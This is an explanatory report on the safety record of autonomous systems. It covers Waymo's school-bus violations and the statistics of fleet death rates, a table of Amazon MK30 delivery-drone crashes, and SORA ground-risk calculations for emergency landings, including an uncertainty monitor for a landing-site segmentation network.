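US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the cars not to obstruct buses, so the software could determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and drive it past. The cars were following a reasonable rule in a situation where it was dangerous, and a monitor for unfamiliar images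 would probably not detect that.

Waymo had finished updating the cars in November, but the violations continued. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and the Atlanta district had documented nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Both districts asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

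On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the NTSB's preliminary findings, which also record five other vehicles passing the bus. Nobody was hurt. The car had detected its own uncertainty and requested help, which Uber's and Cruise's cars failed to do in time.

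On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using its own model, the company estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

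That comparison covers how fast the car reacted, but not whether 17 mph was the right speed. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, in this case 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that began braking at the same point from just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off times, including whether they obey speed limits.

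### How many miles would show that fewer people die

Deaths are too rare for even Waymo's record to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Applied to miles, the 3/n rule for trials without a failure gives 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles.

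Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost match that distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. The calculation counts every death, whoever caused it, so one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for a city taxi fleet because it includes freeways and country roads. It counts a death in a two-car crash once, even though both cars were involved, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. This difference makes the fleet look worse than it is. The miles also need to come from the same software, but Waymo combines miles from many releases, and an old release's record is only indirect evidence about a new one.

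Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. Estimating it to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require data on about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would drive about 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred. Waymo's total grew by about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years.

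Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. A large drop in serious crashes makes a drop in deaths likely, but it doesn't show how large that drop is, because crashes that kill may differ from those that injure. Waymo's researchers simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare death rates, and its published comparison has no separate figure for deaths.

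If Waymo kept driving at the same pace after June, its cars had covered more than 350 million miles by early December 2026. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

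## Delivery drones over houses: the crash record from 2024 to 2026

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars injure people. Amazon gives only round numbers for how many flights its delivery drones have made, and outsiders learn about crashes from federal investigators, bystanders' videos and the company's statements.

### The MK30 and its emergency landing

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers and then flies forward like an aeroplane. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives its cruising speed as up to 73 mph. The drone carries up to 5 pounds and drops the package from about 13 feet. Loaded, it can weigh 82 pounds (37 kilograms), according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a test crash.

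Planning software sets the route of Amazon's MK30 drone before take-off, according to a document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Amazon says the drone's cameras feed a perception system that uses machine-learning algorithms trained to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. In cruise, Amazon says, the cameras watch for other aircraft. During the descent to a delivery, the system looks for things that satellite pictures may have missed, such as clotheslines. Amazon's description includes no error rates. Since the route comes from planning software, the MK30 probably has no learned controller, but it depends on learned perception near the ground.

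A separate computer monitors the flight-control algorithm. If it detects an anomaly, it can switch to a backup controller and send the drone home. Amazon also has a fallback that it calls a safe contingent landing, which Amazon says works as follows:

1. Something triggers it, such as sudden wind, dust, a cell tower outage, emergency air traffic or the failure of several redundant systems.
2. The drone switches to vertical flight on its planned route and descends slowly.
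3. Cameras and radar scan the ground for people, animals, buildings, poles and vehicles.
4. If the spot is occupied, the drone looks for another one nearby.

The fallback therefore relies on perception after something else has gone wrong. In February 2025, Amazon tested the fallback at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as intended, but hit the cart. It came to rest, took off again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. The NTSB did not state in its report whether the drone had detected the cart.

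### Five incidents

The table covers the twin crash at Pendleton two months before that test, and four incidents during commercial service. None of them injured anyone, according to the investigators or Amazon.

| Place and date | Hazard | Did the drone detect it in time? | Fallback | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, 16 December 2024 | False altitude reading | No | None, because the software cut the power | Two drones destroyed |
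| Tolleson, 1 October 2025 | Crane on the route | Not known | None reported | Two drones badly damaged, battery fires |
| Waco, 18 November 2025 | Overhead internet cable | Apparently not | Safe contingent landing after contact | Cable cut, propellers damaged |
| Richardson, 4 February 2026 | Apartment building, with GPS interference | Not known | None reported | Drone wrecked, minor damage to the building |
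| Huntington Woods, 20 November 2026 | Overhead fibre-optic cable | Apparently not | Failed to regain control | Garage roof damaged |

### False readings

At Pendleton, two MK30s cut power to all six propellers within four minutes of each other, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. Without air resistance, a drone falling 217 feet would hit the ground at about 80 mph. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, explains that wrong readings from the lidar, a laser that measures height, led the software to register a landing. A software update had made the lidar more sensitive to rain.

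The role of rain is disputed. Bloomberg describes light rain at the time, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found none in the area. The probable cause in RecallCheck's copy of the record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power, with no mention of rain. The evidence for a software cause is therefore much stronger than for a weather problem.

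Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a safeguard against this. Two metal prongs under the aircraft, called squat switches, moved when they touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the software accepted a landing only if at least two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Its spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting misleading, and said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the newer drone was safer.

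Amazon paused commercial flights in January 2025, citing dust that could disturb altitude readings in Arizona. In March the FAA approved changes to the drone, including its altitude sensing, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon says the drone now combines several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause a crash. That should help if the inputs fail for different reasons. Two drones failed in the same way within minutes because they shared software, and a second lidar running that update might well have produced the same wrong reading.

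Position readings can also be wrong. In Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, an Amazon MK30 drone hit the side of an apartment building after a delivery. The drone was flying vertically, according to Amazon's statement in BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building*. A witness told a local television station that she smelled burning and saw sparks, but firefighters reported no fire.

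Amazon told the city council that the building's size interfered with the drone's GPS (DroneLife, 2026). Tall walls block some satellite signals and reflect others. A reflected signal that travels 10 metres further makes the satellite seem 10 metres more distant, which shifts the calculated position. The drone's software can then place it on the planned route when it is actually beside a wall. This doesn't explain why the cameras didn't prevent the collision. Amazon has stopped delivering to larger apartment buildings in the city.

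### Obstacles missing from the plan

In Tolleson, near Phoenix, two drones hit the same construction crane nine minutes apart. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's factual narratives, which give these times:

- **06:58:** Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions.
- **07:30 to 08:00:** Workers erect the crane, about 1.25 miles from the drones' base.
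- **09:47:24:** A drone leaves on a route about 200 feet above the ground.
- **09:49:03:** Its recorded track ends about 150 feet west of the crane.
- **09:56:25:** Another drone leaves on a similar route.
- **09:58:08:** Contact with it ends about 160 feet east of the crane, after it has dropped to about 60 feet.

The crane reached about 197 feet, and its operator estimated that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. The morning was calm and clear, with 10 miles of visibility, according to the copy of the record at NTSB Reports (2025). At cruising speed, the earlier drone would have covered its last 150 feet in about 1.4 seconds, so the published track does not show whether it tried to avoid the boom.

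Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, an internal review found no issue with the drones or their technology. This could be true in the narrow sense that the drones worked as designed, if the cruise software watches only for aircraft and relies on the planned route to avoid fixed objects. In that case, the fault lies in a plan that depended on two scans a day, one in the morning and one around midday. Amazon then added visual inspections for cranes, which shorten the time between checks but do not give the drone a way to avoid a crane that goes up after the latest one.

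Another, simpler safeguard is to suspend launches along a route when a drone disappears. Amazon launched the later drone more than seven minutes after the earlier one's track ended, so this rule would have prevented the second collision, and it requires no perception. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle suggest a "systemic problem".

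In Waco, Texas, an Amazon drone was climbing away from a customer's yard when one of its propellers caught an internet cable. The Straits Times' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* reports that the motors then shut down and the drone made a controlled descent. A drone of this type falls if all its propellers stop in the air, so some motors may have kept running or the cable may have slowed it. According to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, Amazon said "This was not a crash" and that the safe contingent landing had worked as designed. Amazon paid for the cable and reported the incident to the FAA, which opened an investigation. The NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

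A year and two days later, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed after a delivery. Mint reports that the cable knocked off a propeller and the drone wobbled out of control. The customer had seen that the drone was under a wire before it started to rise. According to the FAA's preliminary report, the drone struck the cable and a garage and became tangled in power lines.

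Amazon said that the drone "landed on a resident's garage", that such incidents are extremely rare and that it investigates each one. The FAA is investigating. Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026) reported on 23 November that the NTSB was gathering information and had not decided whether to open a formal investigation.

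Both cable collisions happened while the drone was climbing. A drone that exactly retraces its descent should not hit a cable it has just passed, so each drone must have moved sideways near the ground or passed so close to the cable while descending that a small drift was enough. Amazon says its cameras scan the area below the drone, and that view would be of little use during a climb. Checking above the drone before it climbs, or making it retrace its descent, might therefore help more than better detection of objects on the ground.

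### How far a neural network was involved

No official finding lists a neural network as the cause of a crash. The official cause at Pendleton was an altitude error from a software update, and Amazon attributed the Richardson crash to a positioning error. Tolleson, Waco and Huntington Woods involved obstacles that were not accounted for in the route. Investigators have not attributed any of the five to a mechanical fault, though removing the squat switches was a hardware decision that may have made the Pendleton crashes possible.

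The collisions with obstacles are the most likely to involve the trained perception system, but they have several possible explanations. The software may not have been checking for fixed objects in that phase of flight, the object may have been outside the cameras' view, or the network may have missed the object in a usable image. Cables are hard to see even in a good image. If a camera has a 90-degree view 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so a cable 1 centimetre thick is only about half a pixel wide.

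To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the camera images and the detector's output from the seconds before impact, like the labels the NTSB published for the Tempe crash. Investigators have downloaded the flight data from the Tolleson drones, but the NTSB's published narratives cover only their tracks and heights.

Amazon's monitoring computer would probably not have helped in Tolleson, for the same reason that Superialist can miss a drone flying steadily towards an obstacle.

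### A rough crash rate

Amazon told reporters in November 2026 that its drones fly nearly 6,000 times a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages that year. If that means 200,000 to 900,000 flights, the two 2026 incidents in the table give a rate of one per 100,000 to 450,000 flights. At 6,000 flights a day, that rate would mean one incident every 17 to 75 days.

These figures are very uncertain, for several reasons:

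- **Small numbers.** Two incidents are compatible with a true average of anything from 0.24 to 7.2 over the same flights (a 95% confidence interval). With the uncertainty about the number of flights, the rate could be anywhere from one in 28,000 to one in 3.7 million.
- **Missing incidents.** The table includes only incidents that became public. CNBC revealed the Waco collision from a video a week after it happened, and the NTSB wrote no report on it. A similar landing in an empty field might never reach the news.
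- **Changing conditions.** The flights of 2026 averaged at most about 2,800 a day, so a large share must be recent. Many took place in newly added cities, which may have more overhead cables or tall buildings than the earlier ones.
- **What counts.** The Tolleson collision counts as one incident or two, depending on whether the count is of causes or of aircraft. Amazon does not call Waco a crash. Including safe contingent landings would probably raise the count a lot.

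The rate for 2025 is even harder to estimate. FLYING noted in November 2025 that Amazon had not updated its delivery total since passing 100 in 2023.

Amazon flew the MK30 more than 6,300 times during development, which is too few flights to rule out frequent failures. Even if none of those flights had failed, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about one in 2,100, which would still allow nearly three failures a day at 6,000 daily flights.

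The same rule shows that the lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. If none of the 2026 flights injured anyone, the injury rate is probably below one in 67,000 flights, assuming 200,000 flights, or one in 300,000, assuming 900,000. At the current pace, the first limit would still allow an injury every 11 days and the second every 50 days. The risk depends on where drones come down as well as how often, and the next case deals with estimating the danger to people below.

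Amazon aims to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by the end of the decade. At its approximate 2026 incident rate, that many flights would produce between 1,100 and 5,000 such incidents a year. The company would have to reduce the rate substantially to keep the number of incidents from rising.

Wing and Zipline, which deliver for Walmart, had together completed more than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, according to FLYING. At Amazon's rough rate, that many deliveries would produce between 4 and 20 incidents like those in Richardson and Huntington Woods. FLYING gives no crash count for either company, so the total does not show whether they are safer than Amazon. Wing's published test of its anomaly detector used 5,000 missions, but it doesn't give a crash rate either, because the abnormal flights included faults that engineers caused on purpose.

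### Part 108

Amazon flies its drones beyond its operators' sight under an FAA exemption. Part 108, a proposed federal rule, would set general conditions for such flights at low altitude. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the rule had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July and was still there in early December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior Transportation Department official said in July that the final text would be very close to the proposal.

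The most disputed part of the proposal is who must give way. Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position. Crewed aircraft with neither ADS-B Out nor an approved alternative would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, and flights in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas.

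The broadcasts give a drone the other aircraft's position, so it doesn't have to rely on recognising the aircraft in a camera image. The proposal would therefore reduce dependence on a learned detector, but it would require pilots who don't broadcast to look out for small drones. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments in the original comment period addressed these right-of-way provisions. The FAA took further comments in January and February 2026, including on the requirements for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

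Daleo reports in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* that AOPA and others cite Amazon's crashes as a reason not to replace human observers with automated avoidance. The crashes are only indirect evidence, since none of the five involved a crewed aircraft. Amazon says it has tested its avoidance system many times by flying aeroplanes and helicopters at the drone. But a system that passed all of those tests could still fly into a crane or climb into a cable, so rules on giving way to aircraft would not have prevented any of these incidents.

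## Emergency landing in a city: estimating and reducing the risk to people below

At 4.23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, a police drone searching for suspects fell from about 380 feet (116 metres) onto a residential street in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire. The drone, a four-rotor DJI Matrice 300, weighed 7.2 kilograms. Nobody was hurt, but the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), quoted in UKNIP's *Police Drone Crash in West Bridgford Could Have Killed* (2026), wrote that if the drone had struck a person, "it is likely that fatal injuries could have occurred".

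The cause was a locking collar that was not engaged on the Matrice 300's rear right arm. The drone's arms fold for transport, and this one folded in flight. The pilot had put the arms in position at the start of his shift, but the police checklist did not require him to check them again before each flight.

### Nine seconds of warning

About four minutes after take-off, the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the arms. The drone was 355 metres away, and the pilot began to bring it back, according to a second UKNIP (2026) article. Nine seconds later the controller showed a propulsion fault, and the drone spun out of control.

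Nine seconds was too short for a normal landing. At 15 metres per second, the drone would have needed about 24 seconds to get back to the pilot. Descending straight down at 5 metres per second would have taken almost as long. At best, the pilot could have moved the drone over something less dangerous than a street, and once the arm had folded he could not steer at all.

Automatic fallbacks can fail in the same way. When an arm folded on another Matrice 300 over Manchester in 2021, the drone started a built-in emergency landing on three rotors, but it fell in a steep arc and was destroyed, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 300 RTK unreg., Tuesday 3 August 2021*. The AAIB noted several earlier crashes of this kind in *DJI Matrice M300* (2022). After the West Bridgford crash, the police operator made collar checks mandatory, which probably protects against this fault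 better than any software.

### The casualty calculation

The usual way to estimate the danger to people on the ground is to multiply four numbers:

expected deaths per flight hour = losses of control per hour × crash area × people per unit of area × chance that a strike kills.

The crash area is the patch of ground on which the falling drone would hit anyone standing there. Suppose a drone loses control once in 10,000 flight hours, its crash area is 10 square metres, it flies over 4,000 people per square kilometre, and half of the people it hits die. The crash area then contains 0.04 people on average, so the expected number of deaths per flight hour is 0.0001 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.000002, or 2 per million flight hours.

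European regulators compare drones with a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The drone in the example has twice that death rate. The target comes from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), published by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS chose it so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. Version 2.5 was released in May 2024 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body*. The European Union's edition is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), and the UK uses an adapted version.

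The target is set per flight hour, so it allows more deaths as fleets grow. A fleet making 6,000 15-minute flights a day, roughly Amazon's number, would fly about 550,000 hours a year. At exactly the target rate, it would kill about one person every two years.

Each of the four factors can be reduced, though some reductions are easier to demonstrate than others.

EASA counts as a loss of control any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" or that the crew's contingency procedures cannot handle. This includes an unplanned parachute landing, even if it harms nobody. By the 3/n rule, showing that a drone loses control less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 flight hours without a single loss. Police in England and Wales made 82,624 drone flights in the year to May 2026. If these averaged 20 minutes, they totalled about 27,500 hours across many different models.

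The crash area is the area in which a falling drone would hit a person. For a drone 1 metre wide that falls vertically, it is about 2 square metres, because the drone hits anyone whose centre is within about 0.8 metres of its own. If the drone descends at 35 degrees to the ground, it also sweeps through a strip about 2.6 metres long at the height of a standing person, which raises the area to about 6 square metres. A slide of 2.4 metres after impact raises it to about 10. SORA assumes that every type of drone descends at the shallow angle of a fixed-wing aircraft because this gives larger areas, according to EASA's guidelines on the calculation. This assumption is cautious for a multirotor that drops almost straight down.

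Average population density is a crude measure of how many people are at risk. West Bridgford's streets were nearly empty at 4.23 a.m. but would not have been at 8.30. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* uses detailed population maps instead of one average per flight, and separately estimates where a drone would land after each of four kinds of failure.

**Chance of death.** The Matrice 300 was descending at 3,740 feet per minute (19 metres per second) at a height of 250 feet, which gave it about 1,300 joules of kinetic energy. Under a parachute at 5 metres per second, it would have had 90 joules. Police in Taylor, Michigan, fitted parachutes to their drones after one without a parachute crashed in July 2025, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Taylor police drone crashes, department says online video is fake*.

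The table changes one factor of the example at a time. The 5% for a parachute is an assumption for illustration.

| Change | Deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One loss of control per 100,000 hours instead of 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Vertical fall without a slide (2 m²) | 0.4 |
| Route over 400 people per km² | 0.2 |
| Parachute that cuts the chance of death to 5% | 0.2 |

The formula leaves out deaths the drone causes indirectly. If the drone lands in front of a car on a fast road, it may hit nobody and still cause a crash that kills several people.

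### From deaths per hour to a certificate

An operator who uses SORA looks up a ground risk class instead of multiplying these numbers directly. Each class stands for roughly ten times the risk of the one below. For a drone up to 1 metre wide and no faster than 25 metres per second, CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* gives class 4 below 500 people per square kilometre, class 5 below 5,000 and class 6 below 50,000. The drone in the example is in class 5. If it flew over an area with 6,000 people per square kilometre, it would be in class 6, although its risk would be only 50% higher.

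According to *SORA risk assessment*, guidance from the Finnish regulator Traficom, a safety measure generally lowers the class by one point if it cuts the risk by a factor of about ten. The operator then combines the final class with a separate class for the risk of hitting crewed aircraft to get a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. The higher the SAIL, the less often the drone may lose control and the stronger the proof must be.

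At SAIL I to III, the authority may accept the designer's statement that the design complies. At SAIL IV, EASA must check the design and issue a verification report. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, as a crewed aircraft does. A one-point difference can therefore determine whether a small company can afford to fly over a city.

### Choosing a place to land from the camera

An emergency landing system tries to reduce the people factor after something has gone wrong, by steering the drone to a spot with nobody on it. Most recent designs use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category such as "road", "tree" or "person" to every pixel. The rest is mostly geometry:

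1. Label. The network labels the image. From 116 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view and 3,840 pixels across covers 6 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a person seen from above is about eight pixels wide. If the software shrinks the image to 1,024 pixels to save time, the person is about two pixels wide.
2. Exclude. The software marks every pixel labelled as a person, vehicle or road as forbidden.
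3. Add margins. It widens the forbidden areas by the distance the drone might miss by. Under a parachute that descends at 5 metres per second in a wind of the same speed, the drone drifts as far sideways as it falls. If the parachute opens at 116 metres, the drift is 116 metres, and few places in a city are that far from a road. Opening it at 30 metres cuts the drift to 30. If the software knows the wind to within 2 metres per second and aims upwind, the margin for wind shrinks to 12.
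4. Check reach. It removes spots that the drone cannot get to with the time, battery and thrust it has left.
5. Choose, and look again. It picks one of the remaining spots and checks it from lower down, where people are easier to see.

Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, found that some published systems treated roads as good landing sites because they are flat, while others avoided them. The researchers therefore began with a hazard analysis instead of a neural network.

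### A medical delivery drone in a city

The case study is a hypothetical drone that carries defibrillators across a city. It is about a metre wide, weighs 7 kilograms and flies at a height of 120 metres. The possible outcomes of a failure are rated from 1 (negligible) to 5 (several deaths). Causing a road accident is rated 5, hitting a person directly 4, and a fire or a collision with a building or power line 3.

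The drone has four fallbacks, depending on what has failed. It hovers if an outside service is briefly unavailable, and returns to base if communication is lost for good but it can still navigate. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it looks for a place to land. If it cannot do that safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. A Matrice 300 with a folded arm would need this last fallback.

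Under SORA 2.0, the version then in force, the drone was in ground risk class 6, and Guérin and colleagues found no measure that would lower it. The route could not avoid busy areas. A parachute would make a direct hit much less dangerous, but a drone that floats down onto a busy road can still cause a fatal crash. Emergency response measures, such as alerting the emergency services, would take effect too late. The operation was therefore rated SAIL V, or SAIL VI without an adequate emergency response plan.

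One proposal is for SORA to give credit for landing sites chosen in flight. To earn the lowest credit, the system would have to keep the drone off roads, and away from people unless the drone has something like a parachute to soften the impact. It would also have to work in the city, season and time of day of the flight. A medium credit would require margins for wind, delays and single failures, a runtime monitor for any learned component, and tests on footage from the place of operation, which a small drone with the same camera could record in advance.

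### The monitor

Guérin and colleagues based landing-site selection on MSDnet, a segmentation network trained on UAVid, a set of 300 high-resolution drone images labelled with eight categories, three of which together represent busy roads. MSDnet selects a candidate spot, the monitor checks that part of the image, and a decision module lands the drone, requests another spot or ends the flight.

The monitor uses Monte Carlo dropout, like the ground robot's collision predictor, and runs each image section through the network ten times. For each pixel and each road category, it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the scores. The pixel counts as safe only if

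μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125.

The limit is one eighth (0.125), the score from a blind guess among eight categories. If a pixel has a mean road score of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, adding three standard deviations to the mean gives 0.11, and the pixel passes. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.04, the result is 0.17, and the monitor rejects the pixel. The rule errs towards marking other ground as road, which is the safer mistake in an emergency landing.

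The monitor can still miss a road. If the network mistakes sunlit asphalt for grass in all ten runs, the spread is small and the pixel passes. This can also happen by chance. If each run had an independent 10% chance of recognising the road, there would be a 35% chance that all ten missed it. The monitor also checks only for roads, not people, so only the parachute reduces the risk to people in the landing area.

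The check is also slow. On a workstation graphics card, ten runs on a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel section took just under five seconds, and a full image took more than a minute. In West Bridgford, checking one such section would have taken more than half of the warning time. In the remaining four seconds, a hovering drone that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds and brakes for two moves only 12 metres. The software would therefore have to keep a checked landing site ready throughout the flight, much as the drone that consulted language models picked possible roofs in advance.

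Guérin and colleagues published results for two images, with sections they selected by hand. The network did reasonably well on a UAVid test image. It clearly failed on a picture taken at sunset from a different height, where the monitor flagged a large part of the road the network had missed. The team also reports that the monitor misses many regions containing roads. The test shows that the idea can work, but without error rates it does not show how much residual hazard (errors that the monitor lets through) would remain.

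### What a missed pedestrian costs

The casualty calculation gives a rough idea of how good a landing network has to be. Let c be the share of losses of control in which the drone can still fly to the chosen spot, and m the share of people that the network fails to see. If the spots it considers have as many people on them as the rest of the city, the remaining share of the original risk is

(1 − c) + c × m.

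For the example drone, which started at 2 deaths per million flight hours, this gives:

| People missed | Drone can still steer in 70% of losses | Drone can still steer in 95% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.05 |

A tenfold reduction, worth one point, requires reaching 0.2 deaths per million hours. Even with a perfect network, the drone must still be able to steer in at least 90% of losses of control. If it can steer in 95%, the network may miss at most about one person in twenty. Each percentage point of missed people adds about 0.02 deaths per million hours, as does each percentage point of failures in which the drone can't steer. Improving only the detector can therefore soon stop helping, and a team may do better to add a parachute that works after steering fails.

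At 70%, the system would still bring the example drone below SORA's target of one death per million hours. It would get no point for this, however, because SORA usually requires a tenfold reduction.

The assumption about where people are is optimistic. A network that avoids roads and roofs will often choose grass, and on a sunny Sunday a park may have ten times as many people per square metre as the city average. If the network missed 5% of them, the landings it controls would still carry half of the original risk. The miss rate may also be much higher at night than the 5% average.

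### Evidence a regulator could accept

By the 3/n rule, supporting a miss rate below 5% requires test footage of about 60 people with none missed. These must be independent cases, not 60 frames of the same person, and night, snow or a different camera each require a new set. Showing from flight records that the drone can still steer in 95% of failures is much harder, because at one failure per 10,000 hours, 60 failures take 600,000 flight hours. A manufacturer would have to cause failures on purpose, by cutting a motor or the satellite signal in test flights.

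SORA 2.5 makes it clearer where such a system might fit. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) suggested counting autonomous landing as part of the emergency response plan, one of the three kinds of ground-risk measure in the older version. That no longer works, because the plan in SORA 2.5 covers what happens after a loss of control, such as calling the emergency services, and explicitly excludes control of the drone. A network that looks for empty ground fits better under the new version's "tactical mitigations", which reduce the risk during the flight.

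The system could also reduce the first factor in the calculation, which covers loss of control. EASA treats a landing as a contingency procedure, not a loss of control, if the crew still has the situation under control. Landing in an empty yard at the first motor warning would therefore lower the first factor instead of the third, and the operator can't count the same landing in both.

The credit for a safety measure depends on the weaker of two ratings, how much the measure reduces the risk and how well the applicant has proved that reduction, whichever risk factor it lowers. A network that avoids people very well counts as a low-grade measure if only the operator's declaration supports it. A medium grade generally requires the operator to supply evidence, and a high grade requires the authority or a body it designates to verify the result.

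Lowering the medical drone's ground risk class by one point, from 6 to 5, would lower its SAIL from V to IV, so its maker would need EASA's verification report instead of a type certificate. A second point would not lower the SAIL further, because the drone's risk of meeting other aircraft already requires SAIL IV.

SORA's levels of proof don't specify how to test a trained network. EASA's current concept paper on machine learning doesn't cover a drone that picks its own landing site after losing its link, because nobody is overseeing the drone. The version that would cover such drones is still a draft.
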